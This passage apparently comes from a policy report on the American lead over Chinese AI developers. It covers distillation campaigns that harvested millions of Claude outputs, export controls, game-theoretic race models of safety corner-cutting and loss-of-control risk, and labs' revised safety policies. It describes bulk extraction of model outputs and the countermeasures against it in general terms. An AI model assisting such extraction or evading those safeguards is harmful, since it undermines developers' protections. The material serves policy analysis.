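Distillation works because copying a skill takes less compute than discovering it. American developers now use more than half of their compute for reinforcement learning and related trial-and-error techniques. A Chinese developer can collect the successful answers and train its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its strongest model and raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. But the small model was weak to begin with, and it was copying another DeepSeek model. The gain from copying Claude or ChatGPT is probably smaller for a Chinese model that is already close to the frontier.

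Chinese companies evidently think copying is worth a lot of effort. Anthropic reported in September that five of them had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Most came from a single campaign by Alibaba, which concentrated on software engineering and long tasks, according to ChinaTalk. Coding is where Chinese models are closest to American ones, which fits the idea that copying helped. But coding is also easy to train because developers can check the results automatically, so Chinese companies might have done well at it without copying.

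ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that distillation could keep closing the gap with American models but would make it hard to surpass them, according to Chinese media cited by AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. He banned ByteDance's AI division from distilling other companies' models, partly for this reason and reportedly also out of fear of the White House. His view of distillation supports the case for a high *d*, since a company that only copies would slow down with its source. The ban shows how *d* could fall, because ByteDance now has to develop for itself the abilities it would have copied.

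American developers have begun to cut off the supply by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for accounts that collect answers in bulk. Anthropic's early evidence suggests that these measures have reduced data collection by 90% to 99%, although the company expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers still offer access to Claude in China, and a model's actions while coding remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. If the measures last, they will be the best test of *d* so far. A marked slowdown in Chinese progress during 2027 would suggest that China depended heavily on American models.

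#### Published methods and other channels

Even without distillation, Chinese developers would learn from the United States. They read research papers, hire people who have worked there and save money by not testing ideas that have already failed. Some specialised training data costs far less a few months after American developers have paid for it.

Even so, following the leading developers takes a lot of independent work. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that a company that immediately understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months for a new training run. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they would be unlikely to do if they could copy everything. American developers, in turn, benefit from Chinese work on efficiency, including DeepSeek's version of attention,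 the mechanism a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another, which uses less compute than the standard version.

American chips also contribute to Chinese progress, and tilmanr and Schaeffer count smuggled ones among the abilities China derives from the United States. But chips should not count towards *d*, because a rented or smuggled chip works just as fast when American developers slow down. A slowdown might even free some chips for others to buy or rent, unless export controls kept them from Chinese companies.

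The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. If American developers kept improving their models but released them six months later, *f* would stay at 1 inside the companies and the true lead would not shrink. Chinese developers would have six months less of new American work to copy. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true lead or even lengthen it. Limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the lead, though ChinaTalk thinks they would probably not eliminate it.

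### What export controls could add

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the controls have had many gaps. Nvidia modified its chips slightly to stay within the first rules, and the modified chips helped DeepSeek's rise. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about three million chip components for Huawei through a Chinese intermediary, as Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, described in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*.

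Heim predicted in April 2025 that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year despite the controls. He argued that a developer with few chips can still concentrate them on one excellent model but will struggle to run many experiments or serve many customers. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models did not catch up in 2025. At the end of the year, none had passed OpenAI's o3, which was released in April.

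The controls have probably contributed to the American lead, but their effect is hard to isolate. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits them with helping to produce a seven-month lead. American companies would have had more compute anyway, because they have far more money. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $286 billion in the United States and $12 billion in China, according to Rogelberg. Critics also warn that the controls push China to improve its own hardware, but Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. One analysis cited by Anthropic projected that Huawei's chips would provide only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

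Estimates of the lead under tighter controls are much larger. Anthropic thinks the United States could gain a 12-to-24-month lead by ending both distillation and Chinese access to restricted chips. The Council on Foreign Relations article also predicts a lead of years if Washington closes the remaining gaps in its controls. Both forecasts assume very effective enforcement, and Anthropic would profit from weaker Chinese competition.

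The largest remaining gap in American export controls was remote access. The law controlled the sale of chips but not the rental of their computing power, so Chinese companies could legally use chips abroad that they could not import. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their main models this way in South-East Asia. In November 2026 Washington brought in a rule to restrict such rentals, and ChinaTalk notes that the rentals could soon be cut off.

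Losing this access could mean fewer major Chinese models. Suppose Moonshot could release one only every 12 months instead of every six. If each model were as close to the frontier at release as before, Moonshot would be about three months further behind on average, because it would go six months longer between releases. If each model improved on the last by only the usual amount, Moonshot would progress half as fast and fall another six months behind every year. Other Chinese developers might do better, and the American lead depends on the best of them.

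Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the gap for China as a whole at up to nine months, which would add two or three months to today's lead. A year of American development at half speed would shorten the lead by three months if *d* were 0.5, so the controls could roughly offset that loss. If *d* were 0, the slowdown would shorten the lead by six months, and the controls would offset at most half of the loss.

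Stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead but also reduce *d*, because Chinese developers who could no longer copy American models would not slow down when American developers did. The United States would probably still gain. If the lead had grown to 13.5 months and *d* had fallen to 0, a year of American development at half speed would leave a lead of 7.5 months, compared with four months if copying continued. But the lead would take time to grow that much, and Chinese developers forced to innovate might become stronger competitors than assumed here.

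Amodei wants to widen the lead to make room for pacing. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, he thinks tighter controls on chips and remote access, with better protection against theft, could do this over the next three to five years. But he fears that AI agents could do catastrophic damage sooner, within six to 12 months. Qian objects that nobody in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough, so "get ahead first" could become a permanent reason not to slow down. The formula can at least give the lead needed for a specific aim. For example, to work at half speed for a year and still be six months ahead at the end, the United States would need to start 12 months ahead if *d* is 0, or nine months ahead if it is 0.5.

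## What race models say about a shrinking lead and safety

Formal models support the claim that a shorter lead makes developers less careful, but only if the lead is already short compared with the time that cutting corners would save. In the best-known model, halving such a short lead halves the winner's safety. Other models suggest that competitors who share a serious enough danger can slow down together, and that one company slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them. All these models rely mostly on assumed numbers, so they explain how a race could work but don't forecast the race with China.

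### The lead as room for caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*.

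A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity, or how bad it considers the rival's success. At an enmity of 0, the team does not mind who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader's capability is greater by Δ. The leader chooses a safety level *s*, and the follower decides whether to overtake:

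1. To finish first, the follower must make up the gap by taking fewer precautions. Its safety level must be just below *s* − Δ.
2. Overtaking is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the probability that its AI would work.
3. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*).
4. The follower lets the leader win if *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

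The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same result.

With an enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader can keep its safety level at 0.5 and still win. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.1 to overtake, and it would gain nothing, since the leader's success is also worth 0.1 to it (0.5 × 0.2). If the lead halves to 0.2, the leader's safety halves to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. The leader still wins the race, so the added risk comes from the leader cutting its own safety to stay ahead, not from the follower overtaking it.

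A leader can be completely safe if its lead is at least as large as the follower's enmity, so in this example safety would not change if the lead shrank from 1.2 to 0.9.

Applying this to the American lead requires converting months into the model's units. A lead of 1 equals the head start a team could gain by dropping every precaution. If dropping them all would save eight months, a four-month lead is 0.5. The table shows the leader's safety at an enmity of 0.8, for a lead of seven months and for the four months that might remain after a year at half speed.

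| Time saved by dropping every precaution | Safety with a 7-month lead | Safety with a 4-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 months | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 12 months | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 24 months | 0.36 | 0.21 |

The United States could lose three months of its lead and remain just as careful if precautions added only 1% or 2% to the cost of training, as Alexander estimated for the rules under discussion in 2025. Losing the same three months would do a lot of harm if making powerful AI safe took an extra year. People who expect alignment to be slow and difficult therefore have the most reason to worry about a shorter lead, although they are also the most likely to want a slowdown.

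### More teams, more enmity and more information

The danger also depends on how many teams compete and what they know about one another. Armstrong and colleagues calculated the average risk when each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting. With μ set to 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

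| What each team knows | Two teams, enmity 0.8 | Five teams, enmity 0.8 | Two teams, enmity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 38% | 75% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% | 52% |
| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% | 35% |

More enmity between teams raises the risk because teams accept more danger when losing would hurt more. Adding teams usually raises the risk too. With five teams instead of two, the top two are likely to be closer in capability, and a team that takes every precaution is less likely to win. An exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and they are less likely to win against many competitors.

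Information raises the risk because it lets teams see when cutting corners would help them win. A team with no information must choose a safety level that suits the average case. Once two teams learn that they are almost level, each knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Knowing everyone's capability can still be safer than knowing only one's own, as in the table, because a leader who can see that its rivals are far behind has less reason to cut corners.

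In the model, the winner's safety depends on the gap between the best two teams. If the teams are companies, the best two are probably both American, because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another. A longer lead over China would then do little to make either of them more careful. It would matter more if the government controlled how fast all American companies moved, because the country would then be a single team.

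### Short races and long races

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models how corner-cutting spreads among competitors who start level and copy whatever strategy works. Developers earn a little in each of many rounds of work, and the first to finish wins a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe ones skip them and work *v* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. Some developers start safe, then copy what their rival did in the previous round.

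In a short race, the prize matters far more than earnings along the way, and two thresholds determine the outcome. Two competitors share the prize equally whether both are safe or both are unsafe, but if both are unsafe they finish *v* times sooner and lose their winnings with probability *p*. Safety is better for the group when (1 − *p*)*v* is less than 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*v*.

That is not enough to make safe behaviour spread. An unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe one, twice what it would get by sharing with another unsafe developer. Averaged over both kinds of opponent, the payoff from cutting corners is 3(1 − *p*)*v* times the payoff from safety. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only when *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*).

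If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the thresholds are 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers choose safety without a regulator. Between 33% and 78%, they would all do better if all were safe, but they cut corners anyway, so Han and colleagues think regulation helps in this range. Below 33%, they find that everyone does better by taking risks, and that safety rules would reduce welfare. The range in which regulation helps widens with more competitors, because it becomes more likely that at least one will cut corners and win.

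In a long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize at the end. Safe developers then usually prevail, because unsafe ones risk a setback and may also lose customers if they are caught. If the danger is low, developers can be too cautious, and strict monitoring holds back useful innovation.

These results suggest that believing the finish is near could itself encourage corner-cutting. But the welfare calculation counts only the competitors' earnings and treats a disaster as the loss of those earnings, so a one-in-three chance of disaster can look acceptable. The public would see that risk very differently if the disaster were human extinction. The low-risk result is therefore of little use for judging rules meant to prevent loss of control, though it may apply to rules against smaller harms.

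### When shared danger stops a race

A competitor may slow down out of self-interest if a disaster would ruin it along with everyone else. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they stop for good. Each further advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm continues whatever its rival does. If the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too.

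If each firm sees at once when the other has stopped, both stop by the time another advance would be too dangerous even if the rival stood still. If firms find out only after a delay, neither can count on the other to follow in time, and both may race until disaster strikes. They may also do so if each thinks its rival is probably the sort that never stops.

In the economists' later model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed *g*, measured as a fraction of the fastest possible AI development. The most capable AI poses no danger while it stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Beyond that limit, the risk grows with how far the AI exceeds it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at the smaller rate β.

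Two cut-offs for the danger of racing separate three outcomes:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms race, and they cannot keep to a joint slowdown.
- Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, both racing and pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can last but permanent racing cannot.

The lower cut-off compares two firms that both race with two that advance only as fast as safety does. Racing adds 1 − *g* to their speed, and each step of joint progress raises profits by α − β, so the firms prefer to race unless the danger is greater than (1 − *g*)(α − β). The upper cut-off applies to a firm whose rival will race anyway. If that firm slows down, it loses the full α from its own progress, so it takes a greater danger to justify slowing down.

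In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is set at 0.9. The leader starts slightly ahead and slows to the speed of safety research while the follower catches up. If the follower then slows down too, both stay safe. If it keeps racing, the leader has given up its lead for a brief period of safety, and its payoff is about 1.5% lower than if it had raced from the start. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

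Secrecy makes such cooperation harder. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a model can build up an advantage before its rival responds. Between the two cut-offs, pacing may therefore last only if rivals find out quickly. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside companies, such as those from METR, could shorten the delay. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous, but they studied teams that choose once and cannot respond to one another. In that setting, learning that a rival is close only strengthens the temptation to cut corners. When competitors can keep adjusting, they can also use information to reward restraint and respond to cheating.

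Both models describe profit-seeking firms, though the economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China. That would require both governments to recognise the danger and respond to it. Trump has called the idea of AI destroying the world a hoax, so he may see too little danger to hold back as the model predicts. People may also respond weakly to risks they know about. In the laboratory experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a higher risk did not clearly make participants more careful.

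### Three companies and a common rule

The economist Li Gan has put numbers on the difference between racing and a common slowdown. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, follows three companies through a period that starts when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The danger in any month, covering loss of control and other catastrophic failures, is:

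λ = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × exp(−*S*)

Here *h* is the danger from a month of using models of that capability. *Ḟ* is how fast capability is growing, and *k* is the danger from each step up in capability, which arises because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. *S* is accumulated safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the companies' usual level adds 1.03 to *S*, which cuts the danger at every later stage by almost two-thirds (exp(−1.03) is about 0.36). Adding up λ over the whole period gives *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − exp(−*H*).

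In this equation, slowing down means researchers know more about safety by the time each new level of capability arrives, but people also live with dangerous models for more months. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, a slowdown would only add to the danger. With the numbers Gan chose, the benefit of learning outweighs the harm of longer exposure.

#### Why each company hurries

Each company decides how much of its compute to use for making models more capable. A company that finishes sooner gets its profits earlier and is more likely to win a prize, which stands for commercial leadership. If it finishes a year before two rivals that finish together, it has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one-third if all three finish at the same time.

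A company compares the gain from speed with only part of the danger that speed creates:

1. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25% to a company through earlier profits and 2.5% through better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75% in total.
2. The company produces only a third of the industry's danger, so slowing down alone removes only a third of what a slowdown by all three would remove. It ignores the benefit to its two rivals, whose businesses a catastrophe would also destroy.
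3. It therefore accepts a month of delay only if the same delay by all three would reduce *H* by at least three times 2.75%, or about 0.083.
4. A common rule slows all three together, and one of them still wins the prize. The companies would jointly accept a month of delay that reduced *H* by only 0.0025.

The companies therefore demand 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay when they race as they would under a common rule. The results differ accordingly:

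| Case | Compute spent on raising capability | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research, but the period still ends because compute doubles every six months and better AI makes research more productive. Amodei and Altman have not proposed anything that drastic, so the version that allows at most 12 months of delay is a better guide to what pacing might achieve. That version would still lower the probability of catastrophe by 28 percentage points.

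Competition for the prize explains much of the danger. If speed didn't affect who won, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%, even though each company would still ignore its rivals' losses. If the companies still competed for the prize but took full account of the danger they created, the risk would fall to 33%. Publishing every discovery immediately would also end the contest, because nobody could get ahead, but Gan notes that foreign rivals could read the discoveries too.

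#### One company's restraint and the Accord

A single company can reduce the risk much less than a common rule can. If one of the three cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would achieve. If one company makes a milder cut, to 10%, the risk falls to 68%, compared with 52% if all three do. If the prize were smaller relative to the rest of their business, rivals would respond to a small cut by speeding up.

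Anthropic's six-week delay is much smaller and shorter than these cuts, so the model gives little reason to expect a large direct effect on safety. The delay may do more good if it helps persuade Congress to pass a rule that applies to every company.

Gan also applies the model to the voluntary White House Accord. In the model, the Accord does not slow the race because companies can still choose their speed and gain as much as before by moving faster. Its audits might lead companies to do more safety work, but the companies would then feel safer going faster. If every company raised safety work from 5% to 25% of its compute, racing companies would also raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed.

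The conclusion about speed depends on the assumption that companies already know how dangerous their AI systems are. Real audits could reveal a problem that leads a company to stop, but the race model leaves out surprises like the one behind OpenAI's September pause. The Accord could therefore cause occasional delays even though it doesn't change the companies' basic incentives.

#### How much depends on assumed inputs

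Gan took the figures of 18 months and 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are not findings. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of competition to the level that would make them choose that share. The model therefore shows how much a common rule would slow companies down if they were racing this hard, but it cannot show whether they are.

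A common rule helps less if AI is less dangerous. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the rule lowers the risk to about 4%, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize then also explains less of the gap. If the racing risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed behaviour, however strong the competition is. The model also leaves out what customers lose when better AI arrives years later, so it cannot show that a 69-month period would be best for society.

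### Slowing down in only one country

A law that binds only American developers might shorten their lead, make them more careful, or do both. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, these have very different effects. Take again a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.8, so that the American leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%:

- **A data-centre ban halves the lead.** The leader still wins, but its safety falls to 0.25 and the risk rises to 75%.
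- **A law requires a safety level of 0.75.** China can now win with a safety level just below 0.35. This is worth about 0.35 to China, while letting America win is worth only 0.15, so China overtakes and the risk is about 65%.
- **A law requires complete safety.** China can win with a safety level just below 0.6. The risk falls to about 40%, but China builds the first powerful AI.

A moderate safety law can therefore make a disaster more likely if it demands more caution than the US lead allows, while a very strict one can make a disaster less likely but let China win. If the lead were 0.8 or more, the United States could meet even the strictest requirement and still finish first.

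A leader might also choose to pause without a law. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculated when it would be in a country's interest to do so while its rival raced towards superintelligence. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of losing control. *C* is how bad that would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely. In their main example, where the loser gets nothing even if the winner's AI is safe, the leader pauses alone if:

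*C* ≥ 19.7*q* − 1

Here *q* is the probability that the leader would lose if both countries raced, and *C* is how bad losing control would be relative to how good winning would be. With a lead of 0.2 on the model's scale, *q* is about 12%, and the leader pauses if *C* is at least 1.4. If the lead halves to 0.1, *q* rises to 27%, and the leader pauses only if *C* is at least 4.3. A government that put *C* at 2 would pause with the larger lead but race with the smaller one.

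A shorter lead can also make a joint pause easier. A follower that already has a good chance of winning without cutting corners has less to gain by exploiting the leader's pause. If both governments put *C* at 3, the follower would race against a paused leader when the lead was 0.2, but would prefer to pause too when it was 0.1. Even then, both countries might race if neither trusted the other.

#### How long a paused leader stays ahead

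Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the model of three companies to a leading country and a follower. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the gap closes and there is less left to copy. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed:

time to catch up ÷ lead = (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) ÷ *u*

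Here *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, measured when the leader stops. If half of China's progress came from copying, *u* would be 1 and the ratio 1.39. A seven-month American lead would then last just under ten months after a complete stop. If copying ended as soon as the leader stopped, the lead would last 14 months. China catches up sooner in this model because it can still copy what American developers have already built.

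A leader that slows down without stopping is in a better position. The follower never overtakes it as long as the leader advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, though the lead keeps shrinking. With *u* at 1, the United States could work at about half speed without being overtaken. This assumes that China's own research does not speed up, which it might if Chinese developers also used AI to do more of the work.

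In Gan's main example, the follower starts six months behind and takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. This implies that 81% of the follower's progress initially comes from copying. The 12 months is another assumption from the AI Futures Project, so the 81% is not independent evidence that China relies so heavily on copying.

In the same example, the global probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race, 27% if both pause for 12 months, and 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months. A pause by the leader alone does surprisingly well partly because, in the model, the follower's AI carries no risk of catastrophe until it reaches the level at which the leader paused, which takes the whole 12 months. The leader gains a year of safety research before the most dangerous stage and restarts just in time to stay ahead.

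Other rules that apply to only one country can backfire. Gan finds that a monthly limit on risk makes the leader's own AI safer but increases the danger to the world if the follower keeps racing. A required wait before developers use new models for research, like the 60 to 90 days Amodei proposes, has the same effect. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, so the follower catches up when AI is most capable and most dangerous. If the United States slows down alone, an early pause may therefore be safer than a late one.

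### One prize, a finish line and equal risk

Most of these models assume that the winner gains a large advantage that the loser cannot share. If Arbel and Tokson are right that a lead does not last, there is much less reason to cut corners. In Roussel and colleagues' example, halving the winner's advantage lowers the required *C* from 4.3 to 1.7 when the lead is 0.1, so a leader would be much more willing to pause alone.

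The follower's view of the prize matters as much as the leader's. In the derivation of Δ/*e*, China's enmity limits how cautious the United States can be as leader, because China decides whether to overtake. When Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins", he may be strengthening China's reason to take risks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, models in which the follower always races at full speed exaggerate the danger of the United States slowing down alone, but American policy could lead China to race that way.

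The results depend even more on whether the race is assumed to end when one country finishes. Armstrong and colleagues count only the danger from the first powerful AI, and Gan's main example assumes that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI for defence. In Gan's example, a 24-month pause by both countries lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7%. If the follower instead goes on to build equally powerful AI, the same pause leaves the probability at 79%. In that case, a safe American victory would be of limited use unless it also made the Chinese project safer or stopped it.

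The models also differ on whether it matters who leads. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger depends only on how far the most capable AI has outrun safety knowledge, so an American leader and a Chinese one with the same capability are equally dangerous. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the follower gains safety knowledge at half the leader's usual rate, which makes a change of leader more dangerous. That slower rate is also an assumption, and if Chinese developers could learn as much about safety as American ones, or copy safety methods as readily as they copy capabilities, the United States would give up less safety by letting them draw level.

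## Evidence that competitors cut corners on safety

OpenAI and Anthropic both state in their safety policies that they may do less on safety if a competitor does less. Neither policy mentions China, and both companies' closest competitors are American, so the evidence for corner-cutting is stronger for the race between companies than for the race between countries. A laboratory experiment found only weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind.

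### An AI race between paid volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han paired online volunteers to play rival companies developing a technology. In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. They could see each other's past choices and progress.

- A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.
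- Two safe players earned 1 point each per round, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.
- A winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in the race. The probability rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.
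- The race lasted at least five rounds. From then on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average of nine.

Two players who were always safe could expect 59 points each. Two who were always unsafe could expect 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. In the two riskier groups, both players would have done better if both had been safe. But a player who stayed safe against an unsafe rival could expect only about 5 points. A single unsafe round was enough to beat a rival who was always safe, and it added little risk.

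The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. On average, they chose unsafe development in 58% of rounds after the first. The rate was 64% in the group with the lowest risk and 56% in each of the other two. Before collecting data, the experimenters had predicted that people would choose unsafe development less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose it. The results supported neither prediction. The experimenters then looked for other patterns, which are more likely than predicted results to be due to chance.

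The clearest pattern was that players responded to their opponent's last move. The odds that a player would choose unsafe development were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. A player with a 50% chance of choosing it after a safe move would have a 70% chance after an unsafe one. Some of this difference may reflect pairs in which both players took a lot of risks throughout. For players whose own last move was safe, the odds were 1.9 times as high in the main analysis, but only 1.3 times as high in a regression that allowed for differences between pairs. The lower estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

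The evidence that falling behind matters is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe development, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of making an unsafe choice by about a quarter. A player who would choose unsafe development half the time when level would do so 43% of the time when one step ahead and 57% when one step behind. This result was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.11) when the analysis left out players' first choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead seemed slightly more likely to take risks. But players got ahead by making unsafe choices, so the effect of leading is hard to separate from the habits of the people who led.

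The experiment suggests that people may match a rival's risk-taking even when little money is at stake. It cannot show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition, because every player had a rival. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI accident could also harm competitors and the public. Anonymous volunteers playing for £2 are also not much like companies, which have boards, regulators and reputations to consider, or governments, which can negotiate.

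If companies behave like these players, a longer lead over China might do little to make American developers careful. They could still copy the risks that Chinese or other American developers took.

### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic publish policies that require stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. Both have relaxed parts of these policies since the start of 2025, as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) show, but the companies mentioned competition for only some of these changes.

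| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level ahead | Unnecessary complexity |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as one of its severe risks | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to weaken safeguards if another developer released a dangerous model without comparable ones | The other model could already have raised the risk |
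| May 2025 | Anthropic stopped requiring its current security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders | The main threats did not depend on such people stealing a model |
| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if safeguards fell behind | Competition and a lack of regulation |

A company under competitive pressure may prefer to give a technical reason for a change. Anthropic made its May 2025 change eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that security standard to. The technical argument may have been right, but the timing suggests the release date could also have mattered.

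OpenAI's clause lets it weaken its safeguards only if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must also judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, responded that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Fortune, 2025).

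The last condition would help little if the other developer had almost no safeguards, because OpenAI could then remove most of its own and still be more protective. The clause covers developers in any country, so a dangerous Chinese model that anyone could download might trigger it. Chinese competition could weaken American safeguards directly in this way, though the clause alone is not evidence that it has.

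Anthropic's change in 2026 was more explicitly about competition. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not keep the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

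Anthropic wrote that a situation in which a competitor forced it to choose between safety and speed "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for. The change is therefore strong evidence that the company expected competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that it had already skipped a precaution because of that pressure.

The new policy makes Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost or sharply accelerate AI progress:

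- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has strong safeguards, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
- If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic makes no firm promise to delay, though it says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

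This resembles the race models in which a developer with a lead can be cautious. It also leaves Anthropic free to continue in the most dangerous case, when a careless competitor is close. But the policy requires Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months, and its board must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on risks that other companies are already creating.

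In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many people who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some have stopped trusting AI companies' safety promises altogether. This loss of trust could encourage companies to cut corners, because a company that doubts its competitors' promises has less reason to keep its own.

### Shorter tests and late reports

OpenAI has greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, according to The Decoder. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, credited automation with helping the company strike "a good balance". This may be true of tests that run automatically, but automation does less to speed up experts looking for unexpected faults. A shorter review is therefore a warning sign rather than proof that the company tested less.

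Late or missing safety reports are similarly ambiguous evidence. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 about three weeks before publishing its first safety documentation for the model, and said the early version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report because it did not consider it a frontier model. Neither company blamed competition. Both may have finished their tests before release, but people began using the models before outsiders could examine the results.

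### When companies accepted delay

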